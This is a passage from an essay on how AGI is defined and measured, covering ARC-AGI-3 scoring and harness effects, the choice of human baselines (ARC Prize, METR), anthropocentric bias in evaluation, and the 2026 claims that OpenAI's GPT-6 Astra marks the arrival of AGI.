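up to a maximum. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels carry more weight.

The rule has changed since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that $h$ was originally the second-best result among ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. The foundation later changed $h$ to the median result among players who completed the level, and raised the maximum to 115%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in the launch figures and 0.50% in the April version of the paper. The easier human baseline probably explains much of that increase.

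Counting actions penalises blind trial and error, as the designers intended. But the count excludes thinking, so a system that imagines a thousand possible moves before making one has used a single action. It also excludes everything that happened before the game began, including the model's training. In terms of Chollet's formula, the test counts one part of experience and is meant to hold priors constant.

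That omission matters when comparing systems. Faisal (*ARC Prize 2026*, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), trained from scratch, scored about 36% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The best large models score above 90% on that test, but they are far bigger and were trained on far more data. The small model might well come out ahead if each score were divided by the amount of training behind it, but nobody has worked out how to do that division.

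### From half a percent to saturation

Scores stayed below 1% for the first few months and then rose very fast.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
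| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns show scores from different harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools during a test. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the three later models, the high scores match ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table that does not list the harness. The standard-harness scores for those models are less certain because they come from Faisal, a secondary source.

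The games also seem to measure something that the grid puzzles don't. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are close on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Some of that gap could come from different harnesses.

### What the harness adds

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

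OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from the result, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed the same effect on the semi-private games.

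| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's settings, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scores 34 points higher with OpenAI's settings and no reasoning than it does in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrects a comparison it and others had published between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

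Astra is the same model in both columns, and it can evidently work out the rules of nearly every game. In the standard harness, it must also decide what to write down after each move, because it can carry forward only its notes. The standard score therefore depends on both how well it discovers rules and how well it keeps notes. Retaining discoveries is a fair part of learning, but the software discards the model's reasoning after each move, whereas human players keep their train of thought between key presses. The provider's settings therefore seem better for comparing a machine with people. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with one another, because every model gets the same treatment.

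Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's makers had built their understanding of the game into it, much as Evans had built his understanding of the puzzles into ANALOGY.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer and that the provider did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

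### Why a perfect score is not AGI

With OpenAI's settings and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. On these games, Astra seems to meet the foundation's definition of AGI. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

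Its reason is that the games are a narrow sample. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and all take place on the same small grid. Someone learning to run a restaurant has to deal with staff who quit and customers who change their minds, and gets no clear signal that the task is complete. Because the definition covers any skill a human can acquire, one clear failure is enough to rule a system out, but success at any number of grid games can't show that it meets the definition.

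The games in ARC-AGI-3 may also have become more familiar to newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on games with common mechanics, but scored below Opus 4.8 on games that combined rules in less familiar ways. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, developers may have begun to raise scores on ARC-AGI-3 too by training models on similar games.

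ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Since leading models usually don't, the squared penalty for wasted actions matters less than its prominence in the formula suggests, and much of a score depends on how many levels the model understands.

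When a test saturates, the foundation builds another. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should appear in early 2027 and will require new ideas, which known methods can't supply. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target". Building new tests is a reasonable way to find out what machines can't yet do, but it leaves the definition without a pass mark, because passing each test leads to a harder one. A natural place to stop would be when designers can no longer find anything that people learn more efficiently than machines, though reaching that point would depend partly on how hard the designers had looked.

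### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI can adapt until it exceeds humans at any task they can do, and it can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They consider speed of learning a practical measure of SAI, since anyone can time how long a system takes to learn something.

Measuring how fast a system learns requires a unit, and these definitions don't settle on one. They refer to "adaptation time" but also to efficiency under "realistic resource constraints". The choice of unit can decide which system counts as faster. If three systems learn to read chest X-rays to the same standard, one might take the fewest hours, another might need the fewest examples, and the third might use the least computing power.

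| System | Labelled X-rays needed | Time | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 hours | $5,000 |
| B | 5,000 | 1 hour | $2,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 3 hours | $20 |

A learns from the fewest examples, B in the least time and C at the lowest computing cost. The number of examples matters most for a rare disease with few recorded cases, and time matters most in an epidemic. Time also depends on hardware, as it does in the speed tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. ARC-AGI-3 at least has a stated unit, the action, but counting actions leaves out cost, which was about $475 per game for Astra's best run in the standard harness.

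Prior training is a more serious problem, because it improves a system's score when only speed is measured. A system that already speaks Finnish needs no time to learn it and would get the best possible score. System A might need only 50 X-rays because its makers had already trained it on millions of other medical images. Chollet included priors and experience in his formula to stop developers from raising scores this way. Without a similar correction, a measure of how fast a system can learn becomes a measure of what it can already do, which is the kind of definition Goldfeder and colleagues want to abandon.

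AlphaFold, their main example, would score close to zero on their proposed measure because it does not learn new tasks by itself. Its engineers tailored its training and design to one task, so they did the adapting, as Evans did for ANALOGY.

They could reply that SAI is the process that produces specialists like AlphaFold, and that no single finished model has to do everything. That reading fits their slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. But only the finished models would then be specialised. The process would have to be able to learn any human task and many others, which is as broad as anything defenders of AGI ask for.

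They reject the definition in OpenAI's Charter because a tester would have to check an ever-growing set of tasks, but their own definition has the same problem, since the set of tasks covered by "any task humans can do" also keeps growing. Defining AGI by speed of learning doesn't solve this, because a tester can only measure that speed on particular tasks, and a system that learns chess quickly may be slow to learn plumbing. Sampling tasks would help, as it does for the Charter, but someone would first have to list the tasks and weight them.

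For tasks beyond human ability, that list depends on "utility". The definition of utility affects the measurement, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave it open because they think the choice hardly affects their argument. If utility means economic value, a treatment for baldness may rank above one for a parasite that afflicts people too poor to pay, but the order could easily reverse if it means social agreement. A system that learned only one of the two treatments would then score differently under each definition. Either definition might also leave out work whose use nobody has yet seen, as was long true of the number theory that now protects online payments.

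This measurement also depends on human ability. Goldfeder and colleagues allow human performance only as a helpful reference early in development. Yet half of their task list consists of things humans can do, and to pass that half a system must do them better than humans. This pass mark also affects the timing, because a tester has to know when to stop the clock, and the only stopping point the definition gives is when the system overtakes people.

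They could remove this dependence by setting a separate target for each task, such as predicting the positions of a protein's atoms to within a stated distance of their measured positions. They would need such targets anyway for tasks that no human can do, because those tasks have no human performance to exceed. SAI would then depend less on human ability than most definitions of AGI do, but someone would have to justify each target.

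The objections from Hassabis and Musk that the paper answers are about whether people are general. Someone could agree with Hassabis on that question and still think that speed of learning is the right thing to measure.

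## Which people set the human baseline, and what the comparison leaves out

Goldfeder and colleagues would time how long a system takes to overtake people, and ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a system makes with the number people needed. Both measures require choosing which people to use. Majumdar doubts that anyone can make this choice properly, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and no standard group or set of conditions exists. He therefore calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison rather than a definition.

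A tester can choose a group of people and state the conditions, but the human baseline depends heavily on those choices. Most adults can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads in ten seconds. With a pencil and five minutes most of them can, and with a calculator nearly all can. Any of these could be called "human-level" multiplication. Expertise, motivation and the rule for combining several people's results can matter as much as tools and time.

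### Five human scores on one test

For *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), 407 people tried candidate puzzles in supervised sessions. They received $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Most puzzles have one test grid to complete, but some have several. The results support at least five different human scores.

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
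| 60% | Average human performance, as ARC Prize's website gives it |
| 62% | Successful attempts at test grids, including puzzles later dropped |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test grids after selection |
| 75% | Successful attempts after selection, counted by puzzle |
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |

A system that scored 70% would beat people on three of these measures and lose to them on two. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* describes the 60% as the score of typical people. Another post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that it is unclear which puzzles that figure covers.

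An average of 60% is compatible with a group score of 100%. If each of $n$ people has a chance $p$ of solving a puzzle, and they work independently, the chance that at least two of them solve it is

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two of them solve it is 99.8%. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, and nearly everyone failed the hardest ones, but Chollet and colleagues removed any that fewer than two people solved. The group's 100% score therefore follows from how the puzzles were selected, and doesn't show that any one person could solve them all. Four people could produce the same score if two of them solved only one half of the puzzles and the other two solved only the other half.

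The human baseline also depends on who is tested. For ARC-AGI-1, the organisers had two people try the private puzzles. They scored 97% and 98% and together solved every one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *H-ARC* (2024) instead recruited people online and gave each puzzle to about ten of them, with three attempts each. For 98.8% of the public puzzles, at least one person found the solution, but the average score on the public evaluation set was about 64%. The two testers scored higher even though, according to Chollet and colleagues, the public evaluation set has generally proved easier than the private one. The two testers may have been more able, more motivated or both.

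Comparing one machine with a group of ten people is also unequal. A tester who counts a puzzle as solved by humans if anyone in the group solved it should give the machine ten attempts, or compare the group with ten different models.

### The people missing from ARC-AGI-3's baseline

ARC Prize planned for ten people to try each candidate game for ARC-AGI-3 and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants. The final set has 135 games. By the formula above, a game that only 30% of people can finish has an 85% chance of meeting the two-person rule. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that most people can solve each one.

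The baseline for each level is the median among players who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who failed. If an even number of players completed the level, ARC Prize takes the upper of the two middle entries, for example the third of four.

Suppose ten people try a level. Four complete it, using 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and six give up. The baseline is 40 actions, and a machine that needs 40 scores 100%. By the same rule, only three of the ten people would reach 100%.

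| Player | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 20 | 115% (the maximum) |
| Second | 30 | 115% (the maximum) |
| Third | 40 | 100% |
| Fourth | 60 | 44% |
| Each of the other six | Did not finish | 0% |
| **Average of all ten** | | **37%** |

The real figure is somewhat higher. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. If that estimate also holds for the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness was above the average tester's score but well below the official human baseline. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who described Astra's later result as "effectively reaching human parity". He was comparing it with the official baseline, which is more demanding than the average tester's score.

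In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum user calls the contrast between humans at 100% and machines below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers chose a measure that was bound to give the result they wanted. This is a fair criticism of the headline but a harsh one of the method, since ARC Prize needed to know that its games were solvable and it published the rule. The headline is misleading because it compares a group's score, which was 100% by design, with the score one machine achieved by playing.

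Some of the people who failed may have given up early. Testers asked participants to finish after 20 minutes, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Each solved game earned $5, so participants could earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one. ARC Prize excluded participants who rushed through games with little effort, but it can't tell how many of the others would have succeeded with more time or a larger bonus. The bonus also didn't reward using fewer actions, although the baseline depends on the number of actions. Models had no stated reason to use fewer actions either, since OpenAI notes that they receive no information about how the test scores them.

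The price of a human attempt depends on which expenses are included. ARC Prize puts it at $12.78 per game in participation fees, or 0.067 cents if only the electricity that would supply the brain's energy is counted. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, so the choice between them could determine whether a model is cheaper than a person.

### How researchers collect human baselines

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of large AI models. It concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims that a model outperforms people.

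Two studies from 2026 show how much such details matter. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task AI models can do without writing out their reasoning, and this required measuring how long the tasks take people. The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks and recorded 733 attempts, of which 495 succeeded. They can't tell how many people took part because their two sets of records share no identifier. People recruited this way probably resemble the researchers more than they resemble the public.

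*Think Fast* also uses only correct attempts to estimate human times. That makes sense if the aim is to learn how long a solution takes, but it can make people look faster than they are. If three people solve a problem in 10, 12 and 14 minutes and two others give up after an hour, the recorded human time is 12 minutes.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 424 fact checkers from the online platform Prolific, who spent about three minutes on each question. They could search the internet and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. These rules suit a study of how people and AI can complement each other, but the scores don't show what people can do unaided. Using these scores as a human baseline for a model would partly mean comparing it with other models.

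*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. These details let readers see what "human" means in a result, though reporting them doesn't improve a poor sample.

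### A scale measured in human working time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses human time as its unit. It pays people to do tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. In simplified form, METR fits the curve

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

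where $t$ is the time a task takes people, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The four hours are the people's working time. The model itself might take ten minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the scale, timed skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If the baseline had come from less experienced people who took twice as long on every task, the same model's four-hour horizon would have been eight hours.

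Comparisons between models depend less on which people set the baseline. If every human time doubles, every model's horizon doubles too, so a model with twice the horizon of another still has twice the horizon, and the rate of progress stays the same. But beginners may take twice as long as experts on a short task and ten times as long on a long one, or never finish it. In that case, changing the people would also change the trend.

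In the 2025 study, 148 of the 169 tasks had measured human times, and the other 21 relied on researchers' estimates. METR used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On the set of very short tasks, 95% of attempts succeeded, but on the other two sets 51% did (286 of 558). At that rate, timing one successful attempt at a 16-hour task would take about two attempts and 31 hours of professional work, assuming that failed attempts last as long as successful ones. Long tasks therefore require the most work to time, and timing several successful attempts at each task multiplies that work.

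Testing the strongest models requires those long tasks. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. To find the point where a model fails half the time, a tester needs enough tasks that the model often fails. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model solves 19 out of 20 of them. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula gives a horizon of 304 hours. If the model failed one more task, the horizon would be 144 hours. The score depends mostly on a single result and on the assumed shape of the curve.

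### Tasks and scores beyond the human range

A human baseline also limits what a test can include. ARC Prize's rule excludes any game that no person could finish, even if a machine could. METR could include a software task that no professional had completed, but someone would have to guess how long a professional would take.

Scores can also stop rising while machines are still improving. *ARC-AGI-3* limits the credit for beating the human baseline because a machine might find an unintended shortcut. Without a limit, completing a 20-action level in two actions could outweigh everything else in the game. But the limit hides real differences. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own search programs in Python. In one run on the public games, the agent reached the maximum score on 62% of the levels it completed. If a later version used half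 as many actions on those levels, its score for them would stay the same. Publishing the number of actions alongside the score solves this problem, and ARC Prize did so for Astra.

### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

Comparisons with people can also mislead when a task is well within human ability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish competence (what a system could do under ideal conditions) from performance on a particular test. They identify two ways human-centred thinking leads testers to underestimate a model's competence.

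One of these, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. Their main example concerns nested sentences such as "The dogs that the farmer who owns the barns feeds are hungry", where the reader has to connect "are" with "dogs" across two other clauses. An earlier study had found that people handled such sentences better than language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

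This supports the proposal by Burnell and colleagues to give people and machines the same instructions, examples and tools. But the same conditions aren't always equally hard for both. In ARC-AGI-3, people see a coloured picture, and OpenAI notes that models receive the same grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines how well models do on these games. *ARC-AGI-3* disagrees, because some models could solve games in the same text format when given a harness built for them. That evidence is weak, since one of those harnesses let the model run programs to extract information from past grids, which could replace some of the model's own perception.

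It can be hard to decide which skills count as part of the ability being tested. In one dispute that Millière and Rathkopf describe, language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. If counting is a separate skill, the failure reveals little about the models' ability to reason by analogy. But someone who wants a system that can solve unfamiliar analogies unaided would still have reason to count the failure against the models.

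Millière and Rathkopf think researchers should settle such cases by examining what happens inside the model. Without that evidence, a defender could blame almost any failure on an auxiliary factor, such as the wording, the format or the time limit, and never accept that the model lacked the ability. One safeguard is to state before the test which changes would be fair, then see whether the model succeeds after those changes.

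The other bias is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model that solves a problem differently from people hasn't really mastered it. For Millière and Rathkopf, competence depends on how widely the model's method works. A model that had learned a general method of addition would be competent even if no person adds that way, while one that had memorised a huge table of sums would not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

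When a definition of AGI uses people as the standard, auxiliary oversight can make a broad system appear narrow, and mechanistic chauvinism can lead a tester to dismiss a high score. Burnell and colleagues avoid mechanistic chauvinism by assessing what a system accomplishes, not how. The Turing test can't avoid it so easily, because an unusual way of solving a problem may reveal that the witness is a machine.

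Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start with human abilities, but object to treating those abilities as conditions every intelligent system must meet. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, likewise question whether benchmarks made for people are the right way to evaluate language models, and argue that alternatives have not been explored enough.

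### Rating the task instead of the people

One alternative is to rate what each task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses 18 scales for demands such as attention, reasoning and specialist knowledge. A language model rates test questions on each scale using written descriptions of its levels. If a system usually succeeds at questions up to level 3 on a scale and usually fails above it, its ability on that scale is about 3.

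A score of this kind doesn't change when a tester recruits different people. It can also cover tasks that nobody can do, as long as someone can say what they demand. Because it measures ability separately for each demand, it can help predict whether a system will manage a new task. For example, a system at level 4 for reasoning and level 2 for specialist knowledge will probably solve a logic puzzle but fail an equally intricate question about tax law.

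The levels may still depend on people, though less directly. One of the scales measures the volume of work by how long a competent person would need, the same unit METR uses. If level 4 were described as "what a university student learns", it would depend on what people find worth teaching and the order in which they can learn it. A scale could also space its levels so that a tenth as many people can reach each level as the one below it. The scores would then change with the population, even if nobody tested people alongside the machine.

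Similarly, a climbing grade describes a rock face and stays the same whoever attempts it, but climbers set the grade by how hard the face is for human hands and feet. A gecko can run up smooth walls that no human can climb, so the grades would poorly predict what a gecko can climb. The height and angle of the face don't depend on human bodies, but they are worse than grades at predicting which climbs people will fail.

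Some of a task's demands can be measured without reference to people, such as the number of steps in the shortest known solution or the number of facts a system has to combine. Testers can check whether these scales, or human ones, suit machines. If a model's success falls steadily as the level rises, the scale captures something that is hard for the model too. The time people take passes this check fairly well for METR's tasks. In the 2025 study, it accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' success rates in a straight-line fit. Those were mostly software tasks, though, and human difficulty would fail the same check for a calculator, whose success doesn't depend on how hard a sum is for people.

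### When a human reference is the right one

For many decisions, people are the right comparison for a machine. An employer considering an AI system wants to know whether it would do better than the person she would otherwise hire. That person will have a computer and probably an AI assistant, so a baseline that allows AI tools is more useful to her than one that bans them. She also doesn't need a representative sample of adults, because most adults would never apply for the job.

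Similarly, a government deciding whether to allow driverless cars should compare them with the people who would stop driving. The AGI Society lists the driverless taxi company Waymo's comparisons of its crash rate with human benchmarks among existing ways of evaluating AI. Suppose that drivers in general have four crashes per million miles, sober professional drivers have two, and a driverless car has three. Replacing private cars with driverless ones would then reduce crashes, but replacing taxis driven by sober professionals would increase them.

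In both cases, the decision determines which people to test, under what conditions, and how to combine their results. A definition of AGI isn't tied to one decision, so whoever writes one has to choose the people and justify the choice. "Adults with an upper secondary education" and "the middle person among those who finished" are both clear enough to measure, but neither follows from the idea of general intelligence.

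## How one AI system fares under different definitions

In September 2026, two executives linked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the arrival of AGI without saying which tasks, which people or what pass mark they meant. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Brockman reshared the post and wrote that the "AGI era" was beginning, "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

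Huang had already used a definition in March, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked when an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang answered that it already could, and added that Fridman "didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026), so a company that held that value only briefly would apparently count. No AI is yet known to have built one. Huang's September post did not mention this standard (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

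A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It separates Astra's results from those of other OpenAI models, which much of the public argument did not do. For example, OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. A more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra helped to formalise and check it, so the proof doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

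Evidence against Astra needs the same care, because it may concern an earlier model. Roytburg describes how the economist Basil Halperin, who denies that AGI has arrived, asked GPT-5.6, which predates Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

### Astra against the main definitions

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
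| Turing test | Not tested | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed versions of it |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Not tested | No one can compute the exact score, and there is no pass mark |
| Nilsson's list of jobs | Not met, if every job counts | Astra has no body, so it can't clean a room |
| OpenAI Charter | Not tested | Results cover samples of computer work, mostly without a human baseline |
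| All human mental abilities (Hassabis) | Not met | Astra does not keep a skill it has learned during a session |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Not tested | No published percentiles |
| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not tested, probably not met | Full marks require long-term memory |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Not tested | No published profile, and no pass mark |
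| Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Met on a sample of games, otherwise not tested | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's settings |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Not tested | Nobody has timed its learning across human tasks |

The verdict on memory is based on *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester was impressed that Astra wrote its own software tools while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, but noted that the learning "dies with the run". A person who works out a game today can still play it next week. A tester who let Astra save notes, as Burnell and colleagues might, could rate its memory higher.

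Judging Astra by the Charter's definition requires evidence about work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives OpenAI's figures for three tests. Astra scored 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. These percentages don't show whether Astra outperforms humans, because an office worker might score 30% or 95% on the same tasks.

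Independent results are less favorable to Astra, though they also depend on the tester's choices. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's version of GDPval. The two models tied at 61 on its overall index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis published a revised index on 7 September, in which Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place at 53. Astra apparently caught up with Fable 5.1 because the index had changed.

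Forrester declares that AGI is here, by a definition it published in August 2025. That definition requires software to pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester finds that Astra barely meets the threshold for two of these three abilities and calls collaboration "the thin leg". Forrester also counts Astra as AGI because it has reached the first of four stages, which requires only effective work "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could reach that stage without working autonomously or across domains, so reaching it is not enough to meet Forrester's own definition.

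In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser found that researchers who have long worked on AGI also disagree. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came years before Astra, when models mastered language. He argues that predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of the world, and that a system that can do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do while reading far less. This is close to Chollet's measure, in which training data counts against the system.

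Goertzel has used Astra and says that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is weak evidence against human-level ability, since a system that matched Goertzel at everything would meet most definitions based on human ability.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. Marcus himself had a test, from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, the two listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI has not succeeded at eight by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it has.

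They say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four would challenge the most proficient people. The table follows the order of their list.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, including the jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
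| Best humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that software can check |

Since only two failures are allowed, a system has to succeed at at least two of the last four tasks. Hardly anyone alive could do that, although Roytburg presents the list as a way to make "a well-educated adult" concrete. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI.

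Passing eight of the ten tasks would be good evidence that a system is general, as the two men agreed, but failing most of them is poor evidence that it isn't, because a generally intelligent person would also fail most of the hard ones. Marcus used the list as evidence that Astra isn't general when he answered Huang. He estimated that it meets one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

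That estimate is one critic's judgment, and he has bet money on the outcome. No panel of judges has tested Astra on the ten tasks. The bet's terms are also more generous than those of an ordinary product test, because developers may adapt a system to each task, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, as long as they don't build ten separate systems.

There is partial evidence on several tasks:

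- ARC-AGI-3 bears on learning new video games, but its games all use the same small grid, and the task covers almost any game.
- Astra's help in formalising the Navier–Stokes proof bears on the last task. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that a system would have to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.
- The proof itself might count as a great discovery if it survives checking, but it would count for the internal model.
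- The obituaries and legal briefs must contain no inventions. Live Science reports that Astra's rate of false statements was 4.2% in OpenAI's internal tests and 51% in a test by Artificial Analysis. Such different figures must come from very different questions, and neither test involved writing an obituary.

Early on, forecasters expected AI to remain unable to do the tasks. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, though only 54 people had taken part.

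### The claim that human-level intelligence had already arrived

In February 2026, seven months before Astra's launch, four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that existing language models were generally intelligent. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, began with a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

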